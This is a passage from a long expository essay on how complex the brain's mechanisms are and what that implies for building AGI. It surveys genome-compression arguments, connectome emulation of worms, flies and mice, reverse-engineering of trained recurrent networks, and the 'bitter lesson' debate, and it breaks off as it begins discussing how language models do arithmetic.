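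Myers rejected the estimate's premise that the design of the brain is in the genome. He called the genome the data and the organism's development the program. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to regulate cell growth. He calculated that Kurzweil's compression would reduce it to about 12 bytes. Yet biologists could not read its function from its sequence, and had to change one protein at a time and measure what happened to the others. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) added that counting the transistors in an Intel processor does not limit the complexity of the games and operating systems that run on it.

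Myers was right that the genome is only part of what makes a brain, but this does not make the bound useless. Suppose that K stands for the length of the shortest complete description of something. Then, roughly:

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(rules of development) + K(input from outside)

If the last two terms are small, so is the first, however long and complicated development is. The chip comparison works only because software comes from outside the chip. An adult brain also takes in a great deal from outside. Skepticblog notes that the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. But engineers can give an AI pictures and speech too. The gap in Kurzweil's estimate is the middle term, which covers the chemistry and cell machinery that turn genes into tissue. A programmer would have to reproduce what these contribute or find a substitute.

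The larger problem is that a short description can still be very hard to find or to understand. People discovered the R-pentomino's outcome, for instance, only by running the Game of Life. Kurzweil accepted this about the brain, writing that the genome specifies processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves, and that the resulting wiring takes about a million times as much data to describe as the genome. His estimate is a good answer to anyone who thinks a brain-like system must need trillions of lines of code, but it doesn't indicate how long people would take to write the million lines.

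It is also compatible with very different numbers of mechanisms. 25 million bytes could specify 250 mechanisms at 100,000 bytes each, or 25,000 at 1,000 bytes each. By the earlier formula for independent mechanisms, if discoveries start at ten a year and the rate grows continuously at 30% a year (r = 10 and g = 0.3), finding all of them would take about seven years for 250 mechanisms and 22 years for 25,000.

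Part of Myers's case has weakened since 2010, when he said that predicting how a protein folds was an unsolved problem and an essential first step towards simulating the brain from its genes. By the end of 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold could accurately predict the folded shape of most proteins, after training on shapes that biologists had already measured. Myers also predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to compute all of a protein's functions from its sequence, and he was right.

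### Rules for wiring

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. The genome must produce the circuits for these behaviours, but in mammals it is far too small to specify each connection separately.

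*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the information a genome can hold with the information needed to list a brain's connections. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which of them connect to which has 302², or about 90,000, entries. Its genome can hold around 200 million bits, more than enough to store the table. The human genome is only about ten times larger, but the human cortex has some 10 billion neurons. Identifying one of them takes 33 bits, so if each connects to 3,000 others, a list of all the connections needs about 10¹⁵ bits, hundreds of thousands of times more than the genome can hold.

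So the genome must contain rules for wiring. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, produces a grid of any size. Other rules depend on chemical markers, which growing nerve fibres use to recognise their targets. But Shuvaev and colleagues point out that simple rules of this kind do not usually produce networks capable of anything as specialised as building a web. They wanted to know whether a small set of rules could produce such a network.

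The experimenters began with a network that recognises handwritten digits and has about 600,000 connection strengths. A second, much smaller network acted as its genome, calculating how strongly any two neurons should be connected from their labels. The experimenters trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to predict the resulting connections, restarted the large network from those predictions, and repeated the cycle. Eventually the small network, with about 2,000 parameters, could generate a large network that recognised 94 per cent of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 98 per cent for ordinary training. In a harder task with colour photographs, a 92-fold compression gave 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network.

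The compressed networks did not generalise very well. A network that started with the digit network's rules was slightly slower to learn to recognise clothes. With the photographs, compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster afterwards, although rules for the early layers did help with the related task of reading house numbers. The networks were also compressed only a few hundredfold, far less than the genome would have to compress the wiring of the cortex. Still, a few thousand numbers were enough to produce a useful innate ability, and training found the rules without anyone having to devise them.

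Zador argued that the human brain shows no sign of a fundamental neurobiological principle that the mouse brain lacks, and that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. He concluded that most of our innate machinery must be much older than language and abstract reasoning, which may be fairly easy to add once that machinery is in place. He expected AI to need something like the abilities of a mouse first. Language models have since acquired a great deal of language without those abilities, so acquiring language does not require all of the older machinery.

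### Counting types of cell

The most precise counts in neuroscience are of cell types. In 2023 a large consortium published atlases of the human and mouse brains. For the human atlas, Siletti and colleagues measured which genes were active in more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three people who had died. They used a computer to group nuclei with similar activity into 461 clusters, then divided these into 3,313 subclusters. For the mouse atlas, Yao and colleagues sorted about four million cells in a similar way and mapped the types in slices of brain tissue. The four levels of their atlas contain 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters.

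None of these figures can be used as the number of mechanisms in the brain. The finest level of the mouse atlas has about 2,000 more groups than that of the human atlas, so counting each group as a mechanism would give a mouse more mechanisms than a person. The difference is probably due more to how the two teams sampled and divided the cells than to the animals' minds. Even within one atlas, the count ranges from dozens to thousands depending on how similar two cells must be to belong to the same group.

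A cell type is also usually not a trick in itself. The clusters include cells that insulate nerve fibres or support neurons. Types of neuron are more like electronic components, in that an ability such as judging depth takes many types, and each type can contribute to many abilities. Much of what a circuit does depends on its connections, which gene activity alone does not reveal. In some cases, though, a cell type corresponds fairly well to a computation. Neurons that release dopamine signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and two types of cell in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, help to start and to suppress actions.

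### Counting computations

In *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), the psychologist Gary Marcus, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and the computer scientist Thomas Dean proposed a list closer to what an engineer would want. They suggested that the cortex has a varied set of elementary operations, like the basic instructions of a microprocessor, which different areas combine in different ways. Their candidates included holding information in working memory, storing sequences, directing attention, making decisions, and controlling which areas exchange information. They were arguing against the hypothesis that the cortex repeats a single standard circuit everywhere.

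This list is short, with tens of entries at most, and engineers already knew how to program versions of most of them. It was a proposal for research and was never meant to be complete. Marblestone soon shifted his emphasis, suggesting in a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording that the brain trains itself to optimise many different cost functions, which measure how badly a system is doing. On that view, a researcher would list the goals of learning and the structures in which it takes place, and learning would produce many of the detailed computations.

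Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, distinguish biological details that constrain the brain's algorithms from those that only support them. Similarly, a limit on memory restricts which programs a computer chip can run, while the way its silicon is treated does not, even though the treatment is vital to the chip. Whittington and Dorrell argue that much of the brain's detail is like the treatment of silicon. For instance, neurons have overlapping kinds of ion channel, which keep them working when the temperature changes.

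Two of the details they consider important are that a neuron cannot fire at a rate below zero and that firing uses energy. Together, these could shape a brain's design. Suppose two neurons encode two quantities, x and y, which vary independently between −1 and 1. If one neuron encodes x and the other y, each needs a baseline of 1 to avoid negative rates, and their average rates total 2. They could instead encode the mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, which contain the same information. But each mixture can fall as low as −√2, so each neuron needs a baseline of √2, and the total is about 2.8, or 41 per cent more firing. A brain that saves energy should therefore tend to use separate neurons for separate quantities, unless the quantities are rarely extreme at the same time, which shrinks or eliminates the saving.

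Whittington and Dorrell tentatively place ion channels, dendrites, glia, spike timing and signalling inside cells among the details that matter less to the algorithm in most known cases. If they are right, an engineer could ignore most of the biologist's list, including most of what Myers wanted to simulate. But they write that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Their best cases come from navigation and memory, and they admit that vision is much harder because researchers often do not know what the task is. They also set aside the question of how synapses learn, which an engineer could not ignore.

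### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes suggests that most of the brain may run a few learning algorithms. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he proposes that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch. He means that these parts at first produce signals that are useless to the animal and become useful only through learning, though their general layout and learning rules can still be innate. The remaining 4 per cent, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, form what he calls the steering subsystem. It contains innate reactions and drives, and it provides signals that guide what the rest of the brain learns.

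The claim about the cortex is the most contentious, and some evidence in Zador's paper seems to count against it. Rat pups form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, and monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces when they first encounter them. Byrnes can explain both findings. A learning system might start building a map as soon as the pup begins to explore, and he attributes the early interest in faces to a crude detector in the brainstem, which directs attention so that the cortex can learn the details. These explanations are reasonable, but the claim is hard to test because an innate ability in the cortex can look like fast learning under innate guidance.

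The cell atlases fit his division moderately well. Siletti and colleagues found especially diverse neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain. In the mouse, the lower parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus, have more types of neuron than the upper parts, including the cortex. We would expect this if the steering subsystem had many specific circuits and the learning system above it were more uniform. But the types also reflect where cells came from in the embryo, so the number of types is weak evidence about what the cells do.

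In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone used Byrnes's division to suggest what AI might be missing. He said that AI researchers tend to train networks on mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next word, and have paid too little attention to the goals themselves. Evolution may have built many specific training signals into the brain, for different areas and stages of development, and these could help explain how people learn so much from so little experience. If so, the brain does have many mechanisms, but most of them are in the steering subsystem. Byrnes thinks AGI's designers could leave out many of these, such as the reflexes that control vomiting, because a system that does cognitive work wouldn't need them.

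In his earlier post on the lifetime anchor, Byrnes assumes that intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that people can understand but have not yet discovered, and that differs fundamentally from today's networks. He does not fully believe these assumptions. Given them, he thinks it plausible (a probability above about 25 per cent) that engineers would need less than ten years to go from understanding the algorithm to training AI that transforms the world. He bases this partly on the seven years between AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, and the language model GPT-2 in 2019. He gives no date for when someone will understand the algorithm.

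The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa doubts that anyone can divide the brain into parts with separate jobs. In *The Entangled Brain* (2022), he argues that perception, emotion, thought and action depend on large networks of regions, and that a single region contributes to many of them. The amygdala, for example, popularly known as the brain's fear centre, also takes part in attention and decision-making, and fear involves many other regions. His evidence includes the enormous number of pathways between regions and the way activity in distant regions rises and falls together. He treats the network as the useful unit, and the regions in it can change with the situation.

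This is the best support from neuroscience for the word "coupled" in the second premise. It makes the list of mechanisms harder to define, though not necessarily longer. An engineer copying the brain one function at a time would face high design complexity, because a change meant for attention would also affect emotion and memory.

Pessoa and Byrnes partly answer different questions. Pessoa asks which regions produce an ability in an adult, while Byrnes asks whether the ability came from evolution or learning. Learning could have made the cortex as entangled as Pessoa believes it is, in which case an engineer with a suitable learning algorithm would not have to design that entanglement by hand. But evolution had to build the links between the steering subsystem and the parts that learn. If AGI needs close equivalents of those links, engineers would have to design them or find a way to train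 them.

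## Experiments that learn or copy neural dynamics

Engineers can try to reproduce coupled neural dynamics without first understanding how they work. They can train or evolve a network until it performs a task, or they can measure a real nervous system and rebuild it in software, neuron by neuron. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on systems small enough that they could check the results.

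### Networks that nobody designed in detail

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer analysed a simulated creature that moves left or right to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The objects fall towards it one at a time, and it senses them with seven rays, each of which measures the distance to an object. Its nervous system has 14 neurons: seven attached to the rays, two that drive the motors and five in between. They form a recurrent network of the kind that Funahashi and Nakamura studied.

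Beer used an evolutionary program to find the connection strengths. It varied them and scored each candidate on 24 trials by how close it ended up to the circles and how far from the diamonds. Seven of 14 such experiments produced agents that scored above 90 per cent. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent after 80 generations, and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 new trials with random starting positions.

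This agent first centres itself under the object and then sweeps back and forth beneath it. Under a circle the sweeps get smaller until the agent stops, while under a diamond the agent makes a large movement away. Beer specified only the score, and evolution produced the sweeping, along with some faults. The agent is worse at catching circles that start between the 24 positions used in evolution. It also always catches a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because its body and nervous system are symmetrical and nothing pushes it to one side.

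Beer then explained the behaviour at three levels: the agent coupled to its surroundings, the agent's own contribution, and the individual neurons. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the result "a tour de force of detailed dynamical modeling". Beer needed a 35-page article to explain the 14 neurons, which evolution had produced without any such explanation.

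Larger networks need a faster method of analysis. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for fixed points, the states in which a network would stay if nothing disturbed it. If x lists the activity of every unit and the network's rule is dx/dt = F(x), they define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

The quantity q is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the network changes slowly. A computer starts from states the network passes through while it works and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce q.

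The search finds points that nobody would notice by simply running the network. Sussillo and Barak give a small example:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Both rates of change are zero at (1, ½), (−1, −½) and (0, 0). The first two points are attractors. The third is a saddle, where a small deviation shrinks in proportion to e^(−1.37t) in one direction and grows in proportion to e^(0.37t) in another. The system therefore nearly always ends up at one of the attractors. Minimising q reveals exactly where the saddle is, which watching the system doesn't.

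They applied the method to a network of 1,000 units trained to remember three bits. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three inputs sets the matching output, which must keep that value until the next pulse on the same input and ignore pulses on the other two. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The network moves from one memory to another by way of the saddles. When the experimenters made a pulse gradually stronger, the network's state came closer to a saddle and then crossed into a different memory.

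Nobody had designed these attractors or saddles. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, a redundancy that does not appear in networks whose designers build the memories in. A few points thus explain a network with up to a million connections, but Sussillo and Barak could find them only because the trained network already existed. In *Reverse engineering trained networks*, Barak gives a more familiar example of building a system before understanding it. Phones translate between languages, but the engineers who programmed them typically don't know how they do it.

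### One mechanism for several tasks

Testing whether many abilities need many mechanisms requires a network trained on several tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks on 15 tasks like those psychologists give to people and animals. Most of their examples come from networks of 128 or 256 units. One set of inputs indicates the current task, another presents directions on a circle, and a further input signals when to respond.

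In a task called MemoryPro, a network receives a direction, which then disappears, and after a delay the network must point the same way. In MemoryAnti, it must point the opposite way. A network trained on both tasks used the same ring attractor for each, a ring of fixed points on which each position stores a different angle, whereas a programmer might write a separate routine for each task.

The network handles the two tasks differently only while the direction is present. The task signal slightly moves an unstable fixed point, so the same input pushes the network's state towards different places. If the direction is 30 degrees, the same ring then stores a response of 30 degrees in MemoryPro and 210 degrees in MemoryAnti. The ring has no effect on the output during the delay. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates so that the output connections can read the stored angle.

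Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable pattern a dynamical motif. To check that the two tasks shared one, they changed the task signal from MemoryPro to MemoryAnti in small steps. The ring persisted at every step, which suggests the network had a single ring rather than two similar ones. Networks almost ten times as large also reused motifs across tasks, so a shortage of units did not cause the reuse.

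Shared motifs also made learning faster. The experimenters first trained a network of 256 units on MemoryPro and on DelayAnti, which requires a response in the opposite direction but no memory. The network then learned MemoryAnti quickly when they adjusted only the 256 connections from the new task signal and kept the 65,536 possible connections between units fixed. Networks that had never learned an "anti" task were slower and less reliable.

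If abilities are combinations of shared parts, there are fewer mechanisms than abilities. In a hypothetical example, four ways of interpreting an input, three kinds of memory and two kinds of response give 24 tasks but need only nine parts. The parts in these networks were also fairly independent. When the experimenters silenced one group of units, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. Training had produced something like the nearly decomposable systems that Herbert Simon described, even though it did not explicitly reward this separation and every unit could connect to every other.

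The tasks may have made this outcome likely, because they have many steps in common. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks are modular because the tasks are. Three of the 15 tasks included a step that shared no motif with the others, and for two of those three, adjusting only the task signal worked less well than training the whole network. The abilities of a mind might overlap less than these tasks do, which would make the saving smaller.

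### Learning dynamics from recordings

Sussillo, Barak and Driscoll could inspect every connection in their networks, but researchers who study a brain usually have recordings of only some of its neurons and must infer the dynamics from those. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) provides simulated data, including data from networks trained on the same 15 tasks, so that researchers can test inference methods by comparing the inferred dynamics with the true ones.

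The neuroscientist Daniel Durstewitz and his group in Germany train recurrent networks to reconstruct a system's dynamics from measurements. Chaotic systems are difficult because the corrections that backpropagation calculates can grow out of control, so the group repeatedly pulls the network's state back towards the data during training. It judges the trained network mainly by long-run behaviour, such as whether it visits the same states as often as the original system does and oscillates at the same frequencies.

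By this standard, the networks reproduce textbook examples of chaos well, including Edward Lorenz's three-equation model of convection. In 2025 Christoph Hemmer and Durstewitz presented DynaMix, a model that is trained on simulated systems and can then forecast an unfamiliar system from a short stretch of data without further training. The group has also fitted networks to EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. Nobody knows the true equations behind an EEG, so a good fit is weaker evidence that a network has captured the right dynamics.

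*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes two attempts to learn from recordings of individual neurons across a brain. In one, Simeon and colleagues combined recordings from 284 *C. elegans* worms and trained networks to predict their neural activity. The networks' predictions remained accurate for roughly 20 to 30 steps of 0.7 seconds each.

With the type of network that improved most steadily, doubling the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. Predicting 180 steps ahead, or about two minutes, is nine times as far as 20 steps. If the length of an accurate prediction grows by the same factor as the error shrinks, that would take about 4.9 doublings, since 1.57^4.9 is roughly 9. The experimenters would then need about 30 times as much data, or some 8,400 worms.

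The second attempt used a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish. A model trained on the fish's activity in eight situations predicted the next second of activity in a ninth better than it predicted later activity. Training it first on recordings from two other fish didn't help. Neither model controls a body or receives sensory input, so even a perfect prediction would not reproduce a working animal.

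### Wiring without understanding

More data need not lead to an explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I that engineers already understand completely. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors. A simulation based on this map could run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

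Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as those that add binary digits, and none is specialised for a game. But a neuroscientist who interpreted these results as if they came from a brain might wrongly conclude that some of the 385 were specialised for particular games.

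Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, though they had no direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of the whole chip to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed the steps that engineering students learn, in which a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends stored numbers to a unit that does arithmetic.

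The test was unfair to neuroscience in some respects. The simulation only started the games, and the experimenters did not run simpler programs that would isolate one operation, such as addition. They also warned against generalising from processors to brains, which are built very differently. But they had a complete wiring diagram, perfect recordings and only one type of component, which should have made the chip easier to understand than a brain.

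The same chip supports Cannon's reply to Paul Allen that people can simulate a system they don't understand. The simulation ran the games correctly even though the neuroscience methods could not explain how it did so. The simulation required an accurate map of the connections and a rule for how each transistor responds to its inputs. For *C. elegans*, researchers have had a map since 1986, but they still lack adequate rules for most of the neurons.

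### Why the worm is still missing

John White and his colleagues spent about 15 years mapping the worm's neurons, mostly tracing them by hand through printed electron microscope images. The map combined data from several animals and included about 5,000 chemical synapses. It showed which neurons were connected, but not how strongly one affected another or how each neuron responded to its inputs.

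Zanichelli and colleagues describe several reasons why filling in this information has been so hard:

- Direct electrical recording requires researchers to dissect and immobilise the worm, and captures only one or a few cells at a time.
- A moving worm bends and deforms its nervous system, which makes individual neurons hard to track. The best recordings cover only about half of them.
- Neurons also communicate through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act outside synapses. When Randi and colleagues measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons, the results often differed from what the wiring predicted.
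- As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody yet knows how much this matters for a simulation.

OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began in 2011, has simulated basic crawling. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons drive the body but receive no sensory feedback from it. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds that feedback, and its simulated worm follows a realistic zigzag path towards a chemical. It includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, and its developers checked the models of just five of them against electrical recordings. Although BAAIWorm is an attempt to copy an animal, it relied partly on fitting, because its developers adjusted the properties of the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

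The best evidence that rebuilding a nervous system from its mechanisms is slow comes from work on the worm. Almost four decades after White's map, nobody had produced a faithful simulation of this animal, which has 302 neurons. But some of the delay came about because tools arrived late and effort was limited. Researchers could not control worm neurons with light until 2005, and their data are still scattered across laboratories. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation of any kind. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every worm neuron responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. The project would be expensive, but several laboratories working together could complete it in years rather than decades.

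### Flies, fish and mice

Work on the fruit fly has advanced faster, even though the fly's brain is much larger. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues used a new connectome to simulate more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. They used the chemical each neuron probably releases to estimate whether it excites or inhibits others, and took the neurons' electrical properties from earlier studies.

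They fitted only one number, which sets the strength of every synapse in the brain. They chose it so that strong stimulation of the sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent were correct. For example, it predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and experiments on real flies supported this.

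This is a striking result for such a simple model, and it suggests that much of the detail on a biologist's list is unnecessary for predicting some behaviours. But feeding and antennal grooming are only two circuits, and both are well studied. The simulated neurons are silent unless stimulated, the model leaves out most effects of chemicals such as dopamine, and it has no body. Predicting which neurons trigger a movement does not show that the model could produce the full range of a fly's behaviour.

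Lappalainen and colleagues combined copying with training in a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from electron microscopy. They didn't know the properties of each type of neuron or the strength of each type of connection, so they set those values by training the model to detect motion in scenes from the animated film *Sintel*. Knowledge of the brain's structure and of the task thus replaced thousands of measurements that nobody had made. After training, the model's neurons reproduced properties that biologists had already measured in flies, such as which cells respond to increases in brightness and which prefer particular directions of movement. The match depended heavily on having the right wiring and knowing which connections were inhibitory.

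Engineers can also simulate a fly's movement without copying its wiring. Vaxenburg and colleagues built a simulated fly body with 67 segments and trained an artificial network to control it, partly by imitating the paths of real flies. The simulated fly walked, flew and made rapid turns. It also kept a steady height over uneven ground and flew through winding trenches without hitting the sides. This controller produces a wider range of movement than the connectome models, but biologists can learn much less from it about how a fly's brain works.

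Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Researchers have imaged whole larval zebrafish brains in enough detail to see synapses, but in 2025 they were still correcting the maps. In mice, the largest dense reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the mouse brain.

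### From a cubic millimetre to a person

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the EU-funded Human Brain Project, said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. The project started in 2013, and the next year hundreds of scientists signed an open letter criticising its goals and management. It then moved towards producing brain atlases, databases and computing services. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a whole human brain in the detail Markram had promised.

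Computing power alone was not the obstacle, since other groups have simulated nearly as many neurons as a human brain has, though the neurons were simplified. These simulations tested feasibility and did not copy anyone's brain, because nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain. The largest piece mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

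Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a connectome fell from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome, adjusted for inflation, to about $100 per neuron for recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. These estimates are crude, since mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require the cost per neuron to fall another 8,600-fold.

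The cost fell from $16,500 to $100 over about four decades, halving roughly every five years. At that pace, a billion-dollar map of a human brain would be nearly 70 years away. But that pace may be a poor guide to the future, because automation has recently brought much faster gains. In an early reconstruction from a whole fly brain, published in 2018, people spent an average of 11.2 hours tracing each neuron. By 2021, a project that corrected automatically traced neurons needed only 19 minutes for each.

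Copying a brain also requires more than a map of it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to detect individual spikes, the brief pulses with which most neurons signal. They expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer how the neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which they cannot yet do reliably even in a worm. Anyone who expects AGI to come from a copied human brain has good reason to think it will take a long time.

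Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between an emulation and a simulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. A faithful emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event or report that the memory was missing. Simon pointed out in answer to Landgrebe and Smith that AGI doesn't require such a copy. But a machine that does an accountant's work must still handle unfamiliar accounts correctly.

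## How trained networks acquire mechanisms nobody listed

Engineers give a language model an architecture (its general layout), an objective that measures its errors and a large collection of text, and leave the mechanisms to training. Training adjusts every parameter θ again and again by a rule called gradient descent:

θ ← θ − η ∂E/∂θ

Backpropagation computes ∂E/∂θ, the slope of the error E with respect to the network's parameters θ. Each step moves θ in the direction that lowers the error, and the learning rate η scales the size of the step.

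Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and multiplies its input by w. Its only training example pairs the input 1 with the output 2, so the error is (w − 2)² and the slope is 2(w − 2). If w starts at 0 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the first step takes w to 0.4, the second takes it to 0.72, and after 20 steps it is about 1.98. The network now doubles any number almost exactly, though nobody gave it a rule for doubling.

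For a language model, the error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "226 − 68 = 158" and the model gave 158 a probability of 1 per cent, the error is 4.6. At 50 per cent it would be 0.7. A training step strengthens whatever made 158 more likely. One neuron might raise the scores of all even numbers when both inputs are even. That helps with this subtraction and thousands of others, so training tends to keep it. Nobody has to think of the trick or know that the network has acquired it. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic writes that its models' strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

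### Two routes to general AI

*AI-GAs*, a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Jeff Clune, contrasts two routes to general AI, by which he roughly means AI at least as smart as humans. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then work out how to combine them. Clune thought that most of the field was following this route without saying so. His "very partial" list of building blocks has 58 entries, including attention, several kinds of memory, planning, causal reasoning and continual learning. He asked how many essential building blocks researchers had yet to invent.

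He expected combining the blocks to be extremely hard. A block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, and 58 blocks already form 1,653 pairs. Each block may also be a network that nobody understands, which would make faults hard to trace. The most ambitious attempts he cited had combined about six to thirteen blocks. Combining dozens or hundreds might take a very large team years or decades, on a project like the Apollo programme.

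This is close to the argument that AGI will be slow to build, with learning techniques in place of brain mechanisms. As an alternative, Clune proposed automating the work with an "AI-generating algorithm" that would search for the network's architecture, learning rules, and training environments. He thought the environments would be the hardest part, and that researchers had barely begun on them.

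Clune was optimistic about the automatic route partly because of the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand. Later they designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they trained the whole system, which worked better and transferred more easily to new tasks. Clune also argued that evolution had produced human minds without a designer, so this was the only route he was certain could work. But evolution needed an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knew how much of that engineers could avoid. He thought the automatic route was more likely to succeed first, though he was highly uncertain, and he expected the manual route to produce more useful systems in the meantime.

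Today's language models fit neither description. People designed their attention mechanisms, normalisation and optimisers, all of which are on Clune's list, and still choose much of the training data. But nobody designed a component for French grammar or for subtraction. Engineers did have a list, but it mainly contained ways to help a network learn.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

Clune cited Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which makes a similar argument from history. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997 a chess program using massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Programs beat the best Go players twenty years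 later, after they combined search with learning from games against themselves. In both games, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off.

Sutton accepts the sceptics' description of the mind, calling its contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He therefore wants researchers to stop building those contents in and to build in only methods that can find such complexity, chiefly search and learning. On this view, a long list of mechanisms is a reason not to specify them by hand, but only weak evidence of how long AGI will take to build.

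A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. Successful image-labelling networks used convolution, which applies the same detector at every position, so a designer had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the architecture, arrange the training and label the examples. If they leave something out, the network may never learn it. Brooks cited a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in most kinds of light, but the network had not learned to do this from tens of millions of training images.

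Brooks is right that learning has never worked without design. But a single design idea, convolution, helps a network recognise thousands of kinds of object, whereas a programmer who writes detectors by hand needs new ones for each kind. Each ability now takes much less human ingenuity, even if the total has not fallen. The premise that engineers must identify the mechanisms holds only if each ability still takes a lot of ingenuity.

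He also objected that the approach used too much computing power and energy to be sustainable, since chips were improving more slowly and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. Companies have so far made up for the slower improvement by buying many more chips, but they cannot do this indefinitely. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) reprinted Sutton's essay and asked which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply. Sutton's examples are games, speech and vision, where right answers are fairly easy to tell from wrong ones, but errors are harder to measure in much of the work an AGI would have to do.

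### How language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good place to look for mechanisms nobody designed, because people know several ways to do it and can check whether a network uses one of them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, which is small by current standards. They gave it problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem. If this made the correct answer much less likely, the component was important.

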